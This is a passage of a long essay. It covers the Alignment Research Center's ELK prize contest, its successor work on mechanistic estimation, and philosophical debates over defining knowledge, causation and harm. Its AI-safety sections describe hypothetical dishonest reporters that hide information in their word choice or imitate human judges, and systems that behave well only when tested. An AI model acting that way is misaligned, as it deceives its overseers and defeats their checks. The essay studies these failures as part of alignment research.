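In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited others to play the builder. According to its *ELK prize results*, the centre received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win a prize if it dealt with every counterexample the centre had already listed, even if the judges had a new one. They had a new counterexample for each main family of proposals.

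About half the prizes went to variations on one idea, including an entry by Krakovna and two colleagues. The idea is to reward the reporter if its answers help a second AI with another task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A translator's answers should help because they contain real information about that state.

But a dishonest reporter could hide the same information in its choice of words, so entrants restricted the reporter to short answers and checked that the answers were consistent. The judges then imagined a reporter that hides information in details nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The builder can ban such irrelevant questions, but when people suspect tampering, they also can't determine many relevant details from the video, including whether any tampering took place.

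Sam Marks proposed a different test, based on a series of thefts in which the thief puts a screen in front of the camera. This takes 1 second in the first theft and half as long in each theft after that. By the tenth, it takes about 2 milliseconds and happens entirely between two frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so a translator gives almost identical answers, but a human simulator reports the first nine thefts and not the tenth. Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's state has changed only slightly.

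The judges replied that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. A tiny edit to a sentence, such as inserting "not", can greatly change the world it describes, so an honest translator would also change its answers abruptly.

The centre had already considered most of the approaches, but some of the perspectives, tricks and counterexamples were new to it. It was surprised by how similar the entries were. This might mean that people had found most of the good ideas. But the entrants were responding to the same problem, and probably the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 197 independent attempts would have been.

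The contest also shows how much freedom the breaker has. The predictor was very large in one story and stored sentences in another. The builder needs one method that works in every plausible world, but the breaker can choose a different world for each method. The breaker can therefore adjust a case until it defeats the proposal, much as designers of the earlier formulas could adjust a proposal until it fitted the cases. The centre partly recognised this, and gave prizes to proposals that it could defeat only by making "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption" about the world.

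### How far a story may stretch

When Christiano published the method, Daniel Kokotajlo asked what made a story plausible. He placed the method on a scale from lenient to strict. Some people are satisfied once they can explain how a proposal would work. More careful people look for failures and accept the proposal if none seems likely. Christiano wants a proposal to have no *plausible* failure. A stricter standard would rule out any failure that is logically and physically possible, and the strictest would also demand an explicit argument that the proposal can't fail. Kokotajlo pointed out that Christiano's standard is almost the same as the stricter one if "plausible" is defined loosely, but becomes a search for likely failures under a tight definition.

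Christiano replied that there was no need to draw a firm line. As proposals improve, the best remaining failure story should become less plausible until it is obviously absurd. That is reasonable while the breaker keeps winning with simple stories about thieves and cameras, but less helpful near the end, when somebody has to decide whether the last story is absurd enough to ignore.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the method but asked when a story should lead researchers to stop working on a proposal. For years Christiano had worked on *iterated amplification*, in which people use AI assistants to help them judge the work of more capable AI. Early critics objected that it might fail at translating between two languages when each person involved knows only one of them. Christiano later moved on because of what looked to Shah like a more general version of the same objection,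 and Shah asked what had changed.

Christiano answered that he counts a failure story as plausible until someone shows otherwise, and that there had probably always been some story of how amplification could fail. He had continued because he hoped to repair it, and he saw no sharp line between a large repair and a new method. He had also spent several of those years on applied work. So a researcher who finds a failure story can rule out the proposal in its current form, but still has to decide whether to repair the idea or abandon it.

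Shah also suggested a story that seems to defeat any proposal, in which the designers overlooked some situation and the AI did something terrible in it. Christiano would ask what the AI had learned, why it had behaved well in training and why it then turned on people, and keep adding details until the story either contradicted itself or convinced him. It is easy to see that such a story ends badly, but deciding whether it could happen takes a lot of judgement. Christiano admitted this, and Shah doubted that he could apply the method himself.

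Christiano had used cryptography as a precedent, because its founders also began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into exact definitions. Wei Dai asked why the comparison didn't make Christiano more pessimistic, as it had made Dai. Christiano thought that when systems with security proofs failed in practice, theorists could usually have described the attack beforehand, but nobody had made it a priority. He guessed that for almost any such proof, he could easily find an attack it didn't cover. He also said he might become more pessimistic if he went through cases where the analysis had been subtly wrong.

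If he is right, the stories are good at finding weaknesses, but people may still build the system without fixing them. Cryptographers also assume that an attacker exists, while alignment researchers are partly trying not to create one, and Christiano wasn't sure that the two problems behave alike.

A more practical worry is that the method rejects proposals that would probably work. It rejects a proposal that fails in one plausible world out of a hundred just as it rejects one that fails in ninety-nine. One reader thought alignment researchers were too reluctant to rule out stories by assumption, and preferred to make the risk of each failure low and check it by experiment, as other engineers do.

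Christiano and colleagues accepted that training on easy questions might produce an honest reporter in practice. They still required a method to work in the worst case, because one that works on today's systems might fail soon after AI overtakes people, with little warning and little time to find another. They also thought worst-case research could be quicker, since they could test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

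They still expected a practical attempt to use many of the rejected ideas, and the counterexamples describe failures an experimenter should watch for. Researchers can also work on the practical problem directly. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes one such project, which starts from the observation that people usually find out what a model knows by asking it. The worst-case standard seems sensible for choosing what to study, but it would be a bad reason to reject an easy method that usually works, as long as nobody relies on that method alone.

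### From stories to estimates

In 2021 Christiano gave about a 50% chance that the worst-case problem had a solution, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. He would also have counted finding one simple case that defeated every method and showed why as a success. The 2021 report contains neither a solution nor such a case.

The centre's later work has moved away from reporters. One successor idea, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, is to learn why a system's results normally look good and notice when they look good for a different reason. In the vault, for example, the camera normally shows a diamond because there is one in front of it. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by a researcher at the centre, reports that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture and that work on it was mostly on hold.

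In 2025 the centre adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* (Eric Neyman, 2025) explained with an example. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million, so that the probability of the disaster is one in 10<sup>18</sup>. Estimating this by running the system on random inputs would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs, but a tester who knew about the three parts could estimate each separately, with about three million runs in all.

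The centre's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that an estimate based on a system's internal structure can always be at least as good as one from random testing with the same amount of computing. The estimate must be *mechanistic*, which roughly means it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a system has about a million possible inputs and an expected average output of 0, based on its known structure. If a hundred tested inputs all produce 1, random sampling would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the hundred observed outputs and estimate about 0.0001, unless somebody gave it a structural reason for the 1s. This difference matters if a system might behave well only when people test it.

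The first version of the principle had a counterexample because it let the estimator use a short explanation of the system, and that explanation could contain the answer. Neyman fixed this by requiring good estimates, on average, for randomly chosen questions about the system. A short explanation can't list all those answers, so it has to describe something about how the system works.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) tested the idea on a simple kind of neural network with random weights. According to the centre's summary, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the best methods sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic on networks with four hidden layers, each 256 units wide. They did even better on rare events. With the computing needed for a million random tests, an estimate sometimes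 came within 30% of the true probability of an event that happens once in a hundred million runs.

These networks are untrained. Training creates structure that the present methods don't track, and extending the methods to trained networks is the next and much harder step. The centre plans to watch the structure form during training, partly because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what it does. The judges of the 2022 contest had used the same idea as a counterexample, imagining a human simulator too scrambled for anyone to recognise. According to the 2026 overview, the centre doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe the structure in a network and use it to improve an estimate, and continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag".

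The acceptable amount of extra computing has also grown. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that needed only slightly more computing than ordinary training. Neyman considered a scheme in which finding the explanation takes as long as training the network, which would double the computing required, and thought avoiding catastrophe was well worth the increase.

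## Knowledge, causation and harm: a longer record of definitions and counterexamples

Philosophers were proposing definitions of everyday notions and looking for counterexamples to them long before the Alignment Research Center named these roles builder and breaker. Definitions of knowledge have been tested this way for more than sixty years, compared with a few years for most formal proposals for safe AI.

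### Knowledge

One old definition of knowledge is *justified true belief*, which means that you know something if you believe it, it is true, and you have good reasons to believe it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples to this definition. In the first, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The head of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. He had good reasons for his belief and it was true, but he didn't know that the man who would get the job had ten coins in his pocket.

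In the second case, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but Brown is in Barcelona.

Most philosophers accepted these verdicts and looked for a further condition. In both cases Smith reasons from something false, so Michael Clark suggested in the same year that all of a person's grounds must be true. A case from Ted Warfield shows that this is too strict. A speaker counts 53 people in the audience and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. There are only 52, because the speaker counted someone twice, but the speaker surely still knows that there are enough handouts.

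In 1967 Alvin Goldman proposed that for someone to know something, the fact must cause the belief. The coins in Smith's pocket had nothing to do with his belief, so this handles the first case. But a driver in a district full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, might happen to look at the one real barn and think, "That's a barn." The barn causes the belief, yet many philosophers deny that the driver knows, since any of the fakes would have been just as convincing. Goldman published this case himself in 1976 and changed his theory.

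In 1981, Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. The driver fails this test if a fake might have stood in the barn's place. Saul Kripke then supposed that the barn is red and that nobody can build a red fake. If there had been no red barn, the driver would not have believed there was one. By Nozick's test, the driver therefore knows that there is a red barn but doesn't know that there is a barn.

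The verdict on the original driver may be wrong too. In a 2014 study, David Colaço and colleagues gave such cases to members of the public, who tended to say that the driver did know. If those people are right, everyone who added a condition to exclude the driver was fitting their definition to a mistaken verdict.

Williamson thinks this line of research was overfitting. Philosophers added an "and" when a case showed that a definition was too broad, and an "or" when a case showed that it was too narrow. He compares the results to the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to their model whenever a planet was out of place. The definitions grew longer, kept failing on new cases and didn't converge. They also became hard to believe as accounts of an ordinary word, because people use "know" without effort, while working out whether a long definition fits a case is slow. In *Contributions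 to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson adds that the profession rewarded this by not counting complexity against a definition.

If the repairs were overfitting, perhaps the original definition was right and Gettier's verdicts were the errors, a possibility that Brian Weatherson has defended. Williamson rejects it for reasons that don't depend on anybody's opinion of Smith:

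- People say that animals and small children know where things are, without asking whether their beliefs are justified.
- Many philosophers who start from justification think that it depends only on what is in a person's mind. They can describe two people with the same experiences, reasons and true belief, only one of whom has reliable eyesight. On their own view only that person knows, so the definition fails.
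- In simple formal models, the definition counts something as known exactly when it has the form "A or B", where A is true and the person has a justified belief in B.

The last result shows that Gettier's second case was not an oddity. The belief in that case is true because of Brown's trip, but it is justified by the evidence about the Ford. Williamson thinks an everyday word is unlikely to pick out such an artificial category. He conjectures that no correct definition of this kind exists. If he is right, philosophers didn't reject a correct definition by trusting bad verdicts.

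### Causation

*Actual causation* concerns what caused a particular event, such as this fire, rather than what causes fires in general. Under the usual counterfactual test, which lawyers also use, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Suppose an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes, and either would have been enough to burn the forest down. Removing either one alone would not have prevented the fire, so by the but-for test neither caused it.

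In another well-known case, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. People say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, though the bottle would have broken without her throw.

In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl offered a formal definition of causation. They describe a situation by variables, such as whether Suzy throws, and equations that link them. They then apply the but-for test in altered versions of the situation. If Billy hadn't thrown, the bottle would have broken only if Suzy threw, so her throw passes the test. This method alone would also count Billy's throw as a cause, so they add variables for whose rock hits the bottle and a condition that uses them to exclude his throw.

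*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes how examples forced changes to the definition. In one, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires another gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't fire, and C shoots the prisoner. The 2001 definition counted A's loading as a cause of death because it would have mattered if B had fired and C hadn't. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition also requires the outcome, here the prisoner's death, to occur when only some of those changes to the situation are made. If only C's shot is removed, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so the loading no longer counts as a cause.

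In the next difficult case, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, although the assassin has decided not to poison it. The 2005 definition made the antidote a cause of the person's survival, because the antidote would have mattered if there had been poison. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) added a theory of what normally happens, to rule out such far-fetched alterations to the case. The paper also corrected Halpern and Pearl's mistaken mathematical claim that a cause under the 2005 definition is always a single event, never a combination.

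The 2015 version changed the test so that we imagine changing only the suspected cause, but can hold other facts as they actually were. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because the bottle still breaks without it, whichever facts we hold fixed.

| Event | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
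|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | cause | cause | cause |
| Loading a gun that nobody fires | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Antidote in unpoisoned coffee | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| A vote for the loser of a 17–2 election, once a third candidate with no votes has joined | cause | cause | not a cause |
| Lightning, when the match was enough | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| Antidote, when the assassin adds poison only because of it | cause | cause | cause |

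This history looks more encouraging than that of knowledge. The latest definition is shorter than the earlier ones, easier to compute, and handles several cases that previously required extra variables. We would hope to see these improvements if researchers had found a better idea instead of adding another exception. But most people think the definition still gets the last row wrong, and Halpern uses the theory of normality to correct it.

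The choice of variables also leaves a lot of room to adjust the verdict. In the simplest model of the fire, the lightning and the match are each only part of a cause. If we add variables for whether the fire started from lightning alone, the match alone or both, each becomes a full cause. If we add only the variable for the match alone, the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one. Halpern considers this a strength because the variables reflect what the modeller cares about, but a modeller can also choose them to get the verdict they want.

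### A vanishing share of the cases

In *Actual causation: a stone soup essay* (2010), Clark Glymour, David Danks and colleagues objected to philosophers' method of generalising from intuitions about an infinitesimal fraction of the possible examples. They also argued that examples with more causes raise new puzzles.

Two yes-or-no causes can occur in four combinations, and a rule specifies whether the effect follows from each, so there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible rules. With three causes there are 256, with four there are 65,536, and with five there are 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion. Many of these are the same rule under different names, but renaming the five causes and swapping "yes" and "no" can merge at most 7,680 rules into one, which leaves more than 550,000. For each rule, there are 32 combinations of causes that might actually have occurred. This count includes only causes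 that act in a single step, and the Suzy and Billy case already needs more than one. Researchers have written hundreds of papers on actual causation, but they could never work through that many cases.

Glymour and colleagues illustrated the problem with five people on a ranch who vote on whether to stay by the campfire or go on a round-up. If the first two agree, they decide. If the first disagrees with all four others, the first decides. Otherwise the majority wins. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three vote to stay, so all five go on the round-up.

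Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, all five votes are causes of the round-up, including the three against it. Under the 2015 definition, with the obvious variables, only the first vote is a cause. The second vote is not a cause because if that person had switched, the last four voters would have agreed, and the first would have decided for the round-up anyway. Halpern's intuition is that the first two votes were both causes, and he gets this result by adding variables for which part of the voting rule decided the outcome.

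That answers the example but not the count, because someone would have to choose suitable variables for the other rules too. Halpern's proofs go further. He proved, for instance, that whenever a single event passes the ordinary but-for test, all three definitions count it as a cause, however many variables the case has.

A small sample can still be informative. Five readings are a tiny share of the points on a line, yet they can show roughly where it runs. But philosophers don't pick their examples at random. They mostly publish cases with a few causes, chosen because they break somebody's definition, so success on these cases is poor evidence about the other half a million rules.

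Halpern wrote that he knew of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one, and that the best anyone could hope for was to show that a definition is useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, over forty years of discussion have cast doubt on any simple counterfactual account. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) nonetheless proposes a definition very close to the but-for test, in a formal language for describing sequences of actions.

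### Harm

The philosopher Ben Bradley called the concept of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and suggested replacing it with better-behaved ones. In 2022 two groups tried to define harm formally for use in AI.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, half of whom would have recovered without it.

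| Treatment | Survive | Saved by treatment | Killed by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

A system that looks only at survival can't choose between them, but doctors prefer treatment 1. To capture this, Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened to the same person under a *default action*, in this case no treatment. If *y* is the actual outcome, *y*\* the outcome under the default and *U* the person's utility, the harm is the expected value of

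max(0, *U*(*y*\*) − *U*(*y*))

The average harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that maximises utility minus some multiple of harm will therefore choose treatment 1.

They also proved that, under mild conditions, no objective based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes can replace this one. Any such objective can favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in how actions lead to outcomes. The theorem uses their definition of harm, so it can't show that the definition is right. Better evidence that the definition is useful comes from a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, in which a lower dose reduced harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

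The definition also has to handle philosophers' cases, such as one in which Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, even though they would have made him happy. She hasn't harmed him, and the definition gives that result if the default is that she keeps the clubs. If Alice works in a shop where Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, and she harms him by not doing so.

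Another pair of cases is harder. In the first, Eve is about to steal $2 from Bob, but Alice steals $1 from him first, which stops Eve. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach Eve, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. Both cases have the same equations, yet people tend to say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues therefore let the modeller choose which causal paths to count when working out what would have happened if Alice had not acted. For the theft, they ignore Alice's effect on Eve, so Bob would have kept his $2. For the shooting, they include it, so Bob would have died in agony.

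They argue that these are two kinds of harm, and that people have a different one in mind in each case. That may be so, but they infer which kind people have in mind from the verdict people give. When they use the verdict to choose the calculation, a match between the two is little evidence for the definition.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, made this objection, and called the choice of paths an extra degree of freedom for tailoring results. In their own definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

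1. It leaves the person below a *default utility*, a level that the modeller sets.
2. It is an actual cause, in Halpern's 2015 sense, of this outcome rather than a better one.

But the default utility can also be adjusted to suit a case. The example of a man who keeps his golf clubs has the same equations as that of a diner who doesn't tip a waiter, and the two can have the same utilities. Beckers and colleagues say that the diner harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in much of Europe. They regard this flexibility as a feature.

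Each group then found cases that the other's definition seems to get wrong. Beckers and colleagues imagined a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient, who then has a terrible and very rare reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor caused no harm, because the doctor followed them. Richens and colleagues replied that the question is about the effect of the drug, so the right default is no treatment.

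Their best counterexample in return is a drowning soldier whom an officer could try to rescue. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer does nothing, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't shoot, the soldier would have lived had the officer tried, so the officer's inaction was an actual cause of death and counts as harm. Holding a fact fixed gave the right answer about Suzy's rock, but the answer here is doubtful because the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. Still, the officer had a duty to help and didn't try, so the intuition that he did no harm is less secure than the verdict about the bottle.

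Richens and colleagues also described a theft in which the victim gets his money back. Bob has $1, Alice takes $100 from his credit card, and Eve feels sorry for him and gives him $100. Bob ends up with $1, the natural default, so Alice hasn't harmed him. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern had extended their definition to amounts of harm in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). To get a harm of $100 from that version, the default has to be at least $101 and rise with the size of the theft. Treatment 1 also counts as harmful under that version, because 16% of all patients die under it but would have survived under treatment 2.

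### Putting a definition into a machine

Beckers and colleagues wanted a formal definition of harm because autonomous systems have no informal understanding of it to rely on. But a designer doesn't need to capture everything people mean by "harm". Most of Williamson's objections to long definitions of knowledge concern the meaning of an ordinary word, so they don't apply to a rule that only has to produce good behaviour.

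Designers can also avoid some disputes by choosing a narrower task. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) covers software that helps an expert by narrowing down the possible answers. The software does harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with its help. People can accept this definition without settling harder cases. The user sets a limit on the average harm, and the method looks for all the settings that stay below it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) instead defines harm relative to an AI's internal model of the world, so it concerns what the AI itself would expect.

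In other respects, a machine needs a more specific definition than a dictionary does. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. It assumes that its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into a fence and injures him slightly. Doing nothing would have injured him badly. The manufacturer says that the car's only options were the fence and the collision, so it chose the lesser harm. Bob says that the car could also have warned him, and that he could then have avoided both. The definition lets Bob and the manufacturer identify exactly where they disagree, which is useful in court. But the car needs a single list of options and a single default before it meets the obstacle.

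A badly chosen default action can cause a measure of harm to miss real damage. If the default is doing nothing, Richens and colleagues' measure does not count damage to the fence, or any other injury milder than the collision, as harm. Krakovna and colleagues had the same problem with their baseline for a car on a winding road.

The machine also has to be able to calculate harm. Beckers and colleagues' definition requires a search through possible actions and facts to keep fixed, which they expect to be manageable because their models are small. Richens and colleagues point out that this definition can't be used for their drug model, where the dose can take any value. Richens and colleagues' own definition requires knowing what would have happened to the same patient without treatment, which can't be determined from survival rates alone. The 2024 work on decision support shows that, under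 certain assumptions, data can at least be used to bound the average harm.

Finally, the importance of a counterexample depends on how a machine using the definition would act. If a definition implied that Alice harmed Bob by keeping her golf clubs, it would be a poor account of the word "harm", but a robot that used it might only be too generous with its owner's things. If a definition doesn't count a theft as harm when someone else repays the victim, a robot seeking money would have no harm-based reason to avoid robbing people whose friends would repay them.

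## When agreement with a verdict is evidence

Verdicts have settled most of the arguments so far. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent shouldn't build an arm to press its own shutdown button when a coin lands tails, but people are less sure whether a robot cook should swing an election by serving biscuits. Williamson compares a verdict to a reading from an instrument. If the comparison holds, a match between a proposal and a verdict is evidence for the proposal only if such verdicts are usually right and the proposal could have failed to match.

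### How far to trust a verdict

Many verdicts come from *heuristics*, quick rules of thumb that people often apply without noticing. Williamson (2023) illustrates one in *Heuristics* with a short story. Mary is in London when a man wolf-whistles at her, and she takes a step towards him and slaps him. When asked where she was when she slapped him, readers naturally answer "in London". The story doesn't say that, and her step could have taken her over the city boundary. They are relying on the rule that small changes don't matter, which Williamson calls the persistence heuristic. It is nearly always right, and without it people would have to keep rechecking everything they knew. But anyone who applies it to a full head of hair, removing one hair at a time, ends up concluding that a man with no hair isn't bald.

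Repeating the exercise with more people won't expose the mistake, because everybody uses this heuristic. Williamson finds some comfort in the contradictions, because contradictory verdicts can't all be right, and the clash can lead researchers to the heuristic behind them.

Williamson describes another heuristic in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*. People add up reasons like weights on a scale, which sometimes gives wrong results. An impact measure combines a task reward and a penalty in the same way. If adding is the wrong way to combine them, people may agree with the formula's verdict because their own judgment contains the same error.

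Experimental philosophers look for other kinds of error by giving the same case to many people under different conditions. *The instability of philosophical intuitions* (Swain, Alexander and Weinberg, 2008) used the case of a man who, without knowing it, has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. People were less willing to say he knew the temperature if they had just read a clear case of knowledge. Filan came to doubt the biscuit verdict after considering a second breakfast. It is hard to tell from that alone whether the second case exposed a mistake or just changed what Filan was comparing the first with.

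In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported signs that verdicts on Gettier's cases varied between cultures. In *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, Weinberg accepts that later studies failed to repeat this result and found that people in different cultures mostly judge that the person in the case lacks knowledge. He still lists odd influences on verdicts in general, including personality, the framing of the case and even the font.

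Philosophers who have reviewed this research disagree about what it shows. Edouard Machery thinks that verdicts vary so much that philosophers should stop relying on them for most unusual cases. Joshua Knobe finds them surprisingly stable across groups of people and across situations. Williamson relies on Knobe, but stable verdicts can still be wrong if they all come from one heuristic. In *Standing Up for Philosophy*, Weinberg and Alexander (2025) now think that asking whether intuitions are reliable was a poor way to frame the dispute. They ask instead what experiments can add that a philosopher's reflection alone can't.

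Verdicts are also hard to check independently. Galileo's contemporaries could test his telescope by pointing it at distant mountains and then going to look at them. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, takes this example from Robert Cummins, who argued that nobody should treat intuition as evidence because no comparable test exists for it. Ernest Sosa replied that nobody can check perception as a whole either. Weatherson answers that people can at least check sight against touch, whereas intuition doesn't seem to have separate parts that people could check against each other. Paul Irikefe has since argued that philosophers can learn a good deal from imagined cases even without such a check.

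Perhaps some verdicts don't need checking. *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* separates intuitions that predict something from those that express how compelling a person finds an idea. A chess grandmaster's feeling that White is winning is good evidence, unlike a beginner's, because years of wins and losses have corrected the grandmaster's judgment. But if people are only expressing what they find compelling, it makes no sense to ask how often they are right. The verdict on the vase is mostly an expression of this sort, since the owner knows whether they want it intact. The verdict that an agent does nothing wrong by encouraging people to shut it down is partly a prediction about how such agents would behave, and nobody has had much practice making such predictions.

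That is one reason to doubt verdicts on situations far from human experience. Weatherson notes that many people give a counterexample less weight the more obscure or fantastic it is, and that philosophers sometimes let the theory decide such cases. But a strange setting doesn't always make a verdict doubtful. Nobody disputes the verdict on the asteroid case, though it is far outside anyone's experience. Familiar settings can also produce hard cases. Filan couldn't decide the biscuit case, which takes place at breakfast.

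### Dropping a rule at the first counterexample

A method is *error-fragile* if a single mistake can do lasting damage. Williamson takes the term from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg and applies it to the habit of rejecting a theory as soon as one verdict goes against it.

Suppose each verdict independently has a 95% chance of being right, and some rule gives the right answer in every case. The probability that this rule matches all fourteen of the verdicts Filan collected is 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or about 49%. Researchers who dropped every rule at its first mismatch would lose the correct one about half the time, and they would keep any wrong rule that somebody had patched until it matched all fourteen.

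Weinberg (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, uses a similar calculation to show how little a perfect match can prove. A device that is right 95% of the time reports that all fifteen of a chemist's samples are acids. If every combination of acids and bases was equally likely beforehand, the probability that all fifteen are acids is 46%, though this is the only hypothesis that matches every reading. The hypotheses on which one or two readings are wrong have a combined probability of about 50%.

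A much worse device can be more useful. Weinberg imagines one that is right only 51% of the time, but whose errors are independent even across repeated tests of the same sample. With about 7,000 readings of one sample, the majority will be right 95% of the time. Repeating a test on the better device is pointless because it always gives the same answer for the same sample. Asking more people about a case has the same drawback if they all rely on the same heuristic.

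A mismatch may also come from something other than the theory or the verdict. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a prediction can fail because of a false assumption about the apparatus. Moti Mizrahi argues that a counterexample in philosophy shows only that either the theory or an auxiliary assumption is false, such as the assumption that judging imaginary cases is a good way to find things out. In formal proposals, the derivation may also be faulty, as Filan found with the supervisor case.

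### When to keep the rule anyway

Philosophers don't treat all counterexamples alike. Most people feel that it would be wrong to punish an innocent person even if that produced the most happiness, yet few philosophers think this feeling refutes utilitarianism outright. A theory of knowledge that gets a Gettier case wrong is usually finished. Weatherson thinks that the moral philosophers have the better practice, and he judges a theory in four ways:

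1. It should agree with most verdicts. A miss counts for less if the verdict is weak, if the case is far-fetched, or if somebody can explain why people get it wrong.
2. It should have no unacceptable general consequences. For example, a theory of good decisions shouldn't give different advice when someone merely redescribes the options.
3. It should pick out something important. People once counted whales as fish because they live in water, and later decided that other similarities mattered more.
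4. It should be simple.

Agreement with a verdict can be much weaker evidence if we can explain why people would mistakenly agree with it. Gilbert Ryle thought that scratching your head is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice's explanation for this impression was that people rarely call an action voluntary unless something about it is suspicious, so the remark would be odd but could still be true. Williamson is open to such explanations, but he thinks anyone who blames a heuristic for a verdict should say what the heuristic is, find independent evidence that people use it, and show that it leads to that verdict.

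The biscuit verdict might be a candidate. People who assume that small changes don't matter may overlook that this change in breakfast decides an election. That heuristic could produce the verdict, but there is no evidence yet that people are using it here.

Weatherson's preference for simple theories depends partly on the view that a word tends to refer to the most natural category close to the way people use it. Designers of safe agents can't use that argument, because it gives no reason to think that what people want from a machine is simple. John Norton, in *Model Selection*, denies that science has any universal principle in favour of simplicity. He thinks scientists who appeal to simplicity are relying on background facts about their subject. If so, a designer who prefers the simpler of two penalties needs some fact about agents or people to support the choice.

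*Reflective equilibrium* is John Rawls's term for the result of adjusting principles and verdicts to each other until they agree. He used this method to develop a theory of justice. Filan was doing something like this when the second breakfast cast doubt on the verdict about the first. The method avoids error-fragility, since no single verdict is final. But the freedom to change the verdicts as well as the rule means a theorist can nearly always make them agree.

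In principle, a theorist should drop a verdict only when doing so improves the theory as a whole. Weinberg doubts that philosophers are good at judging this. They have no agreed way to decide which misses count most, and he isn't sure that any philosopher has ever conceded that a rival theory was better on balance.

### Noise, bias and simplicity

Nick Beckstead applied curve-fitting to moral intuitions. In *On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future* (2013), he advised people to trust their intuitions less, to be especially suspicious of any that fit a known pattern of bias, and to judge a moral view by whole classes of verdicts instead of a few counterexamples. *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead’s writing on Bayesian Ethics* explains that the more bias we expect in our intuitions, the less a close fit to them should count. The economist Robin Hanson had argued in 2002 that large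 errors make small bends in the true curve hard to see, so a theorist who expects large errors should prefer simpler moral principles.

Statisticians can put numbers on the trade-off. In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used a criterion from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to explain why scientists prefer simple theories. It gives each model a score, and the lowest score is best:

2*k* − 2 ln *L*

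Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, and *L* is the probability of the data under the model with the best-fitting parameter values. Each extra parameter adds 2 to the score, so it is worth including only if it improves the fit by more than that.

As a rough illustration, suppose a correct rule matches each verdict with probability *r*. Missing a verdict instead of matching it then adds 2 ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)) to the rule's score.

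| Reliability of verdicts (*r*) | Added by one miss | Most adjustable parts worth adding to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 1 |
| 70% | 1.7 | 0 |

If verdicts are 95% reliable, a designer should accept a patch with two adjustable parts that removes a single counterexample. If they are 70% reliable, the designer should accept a patch with even one adjustable part only if it removes at least two counterexamples.

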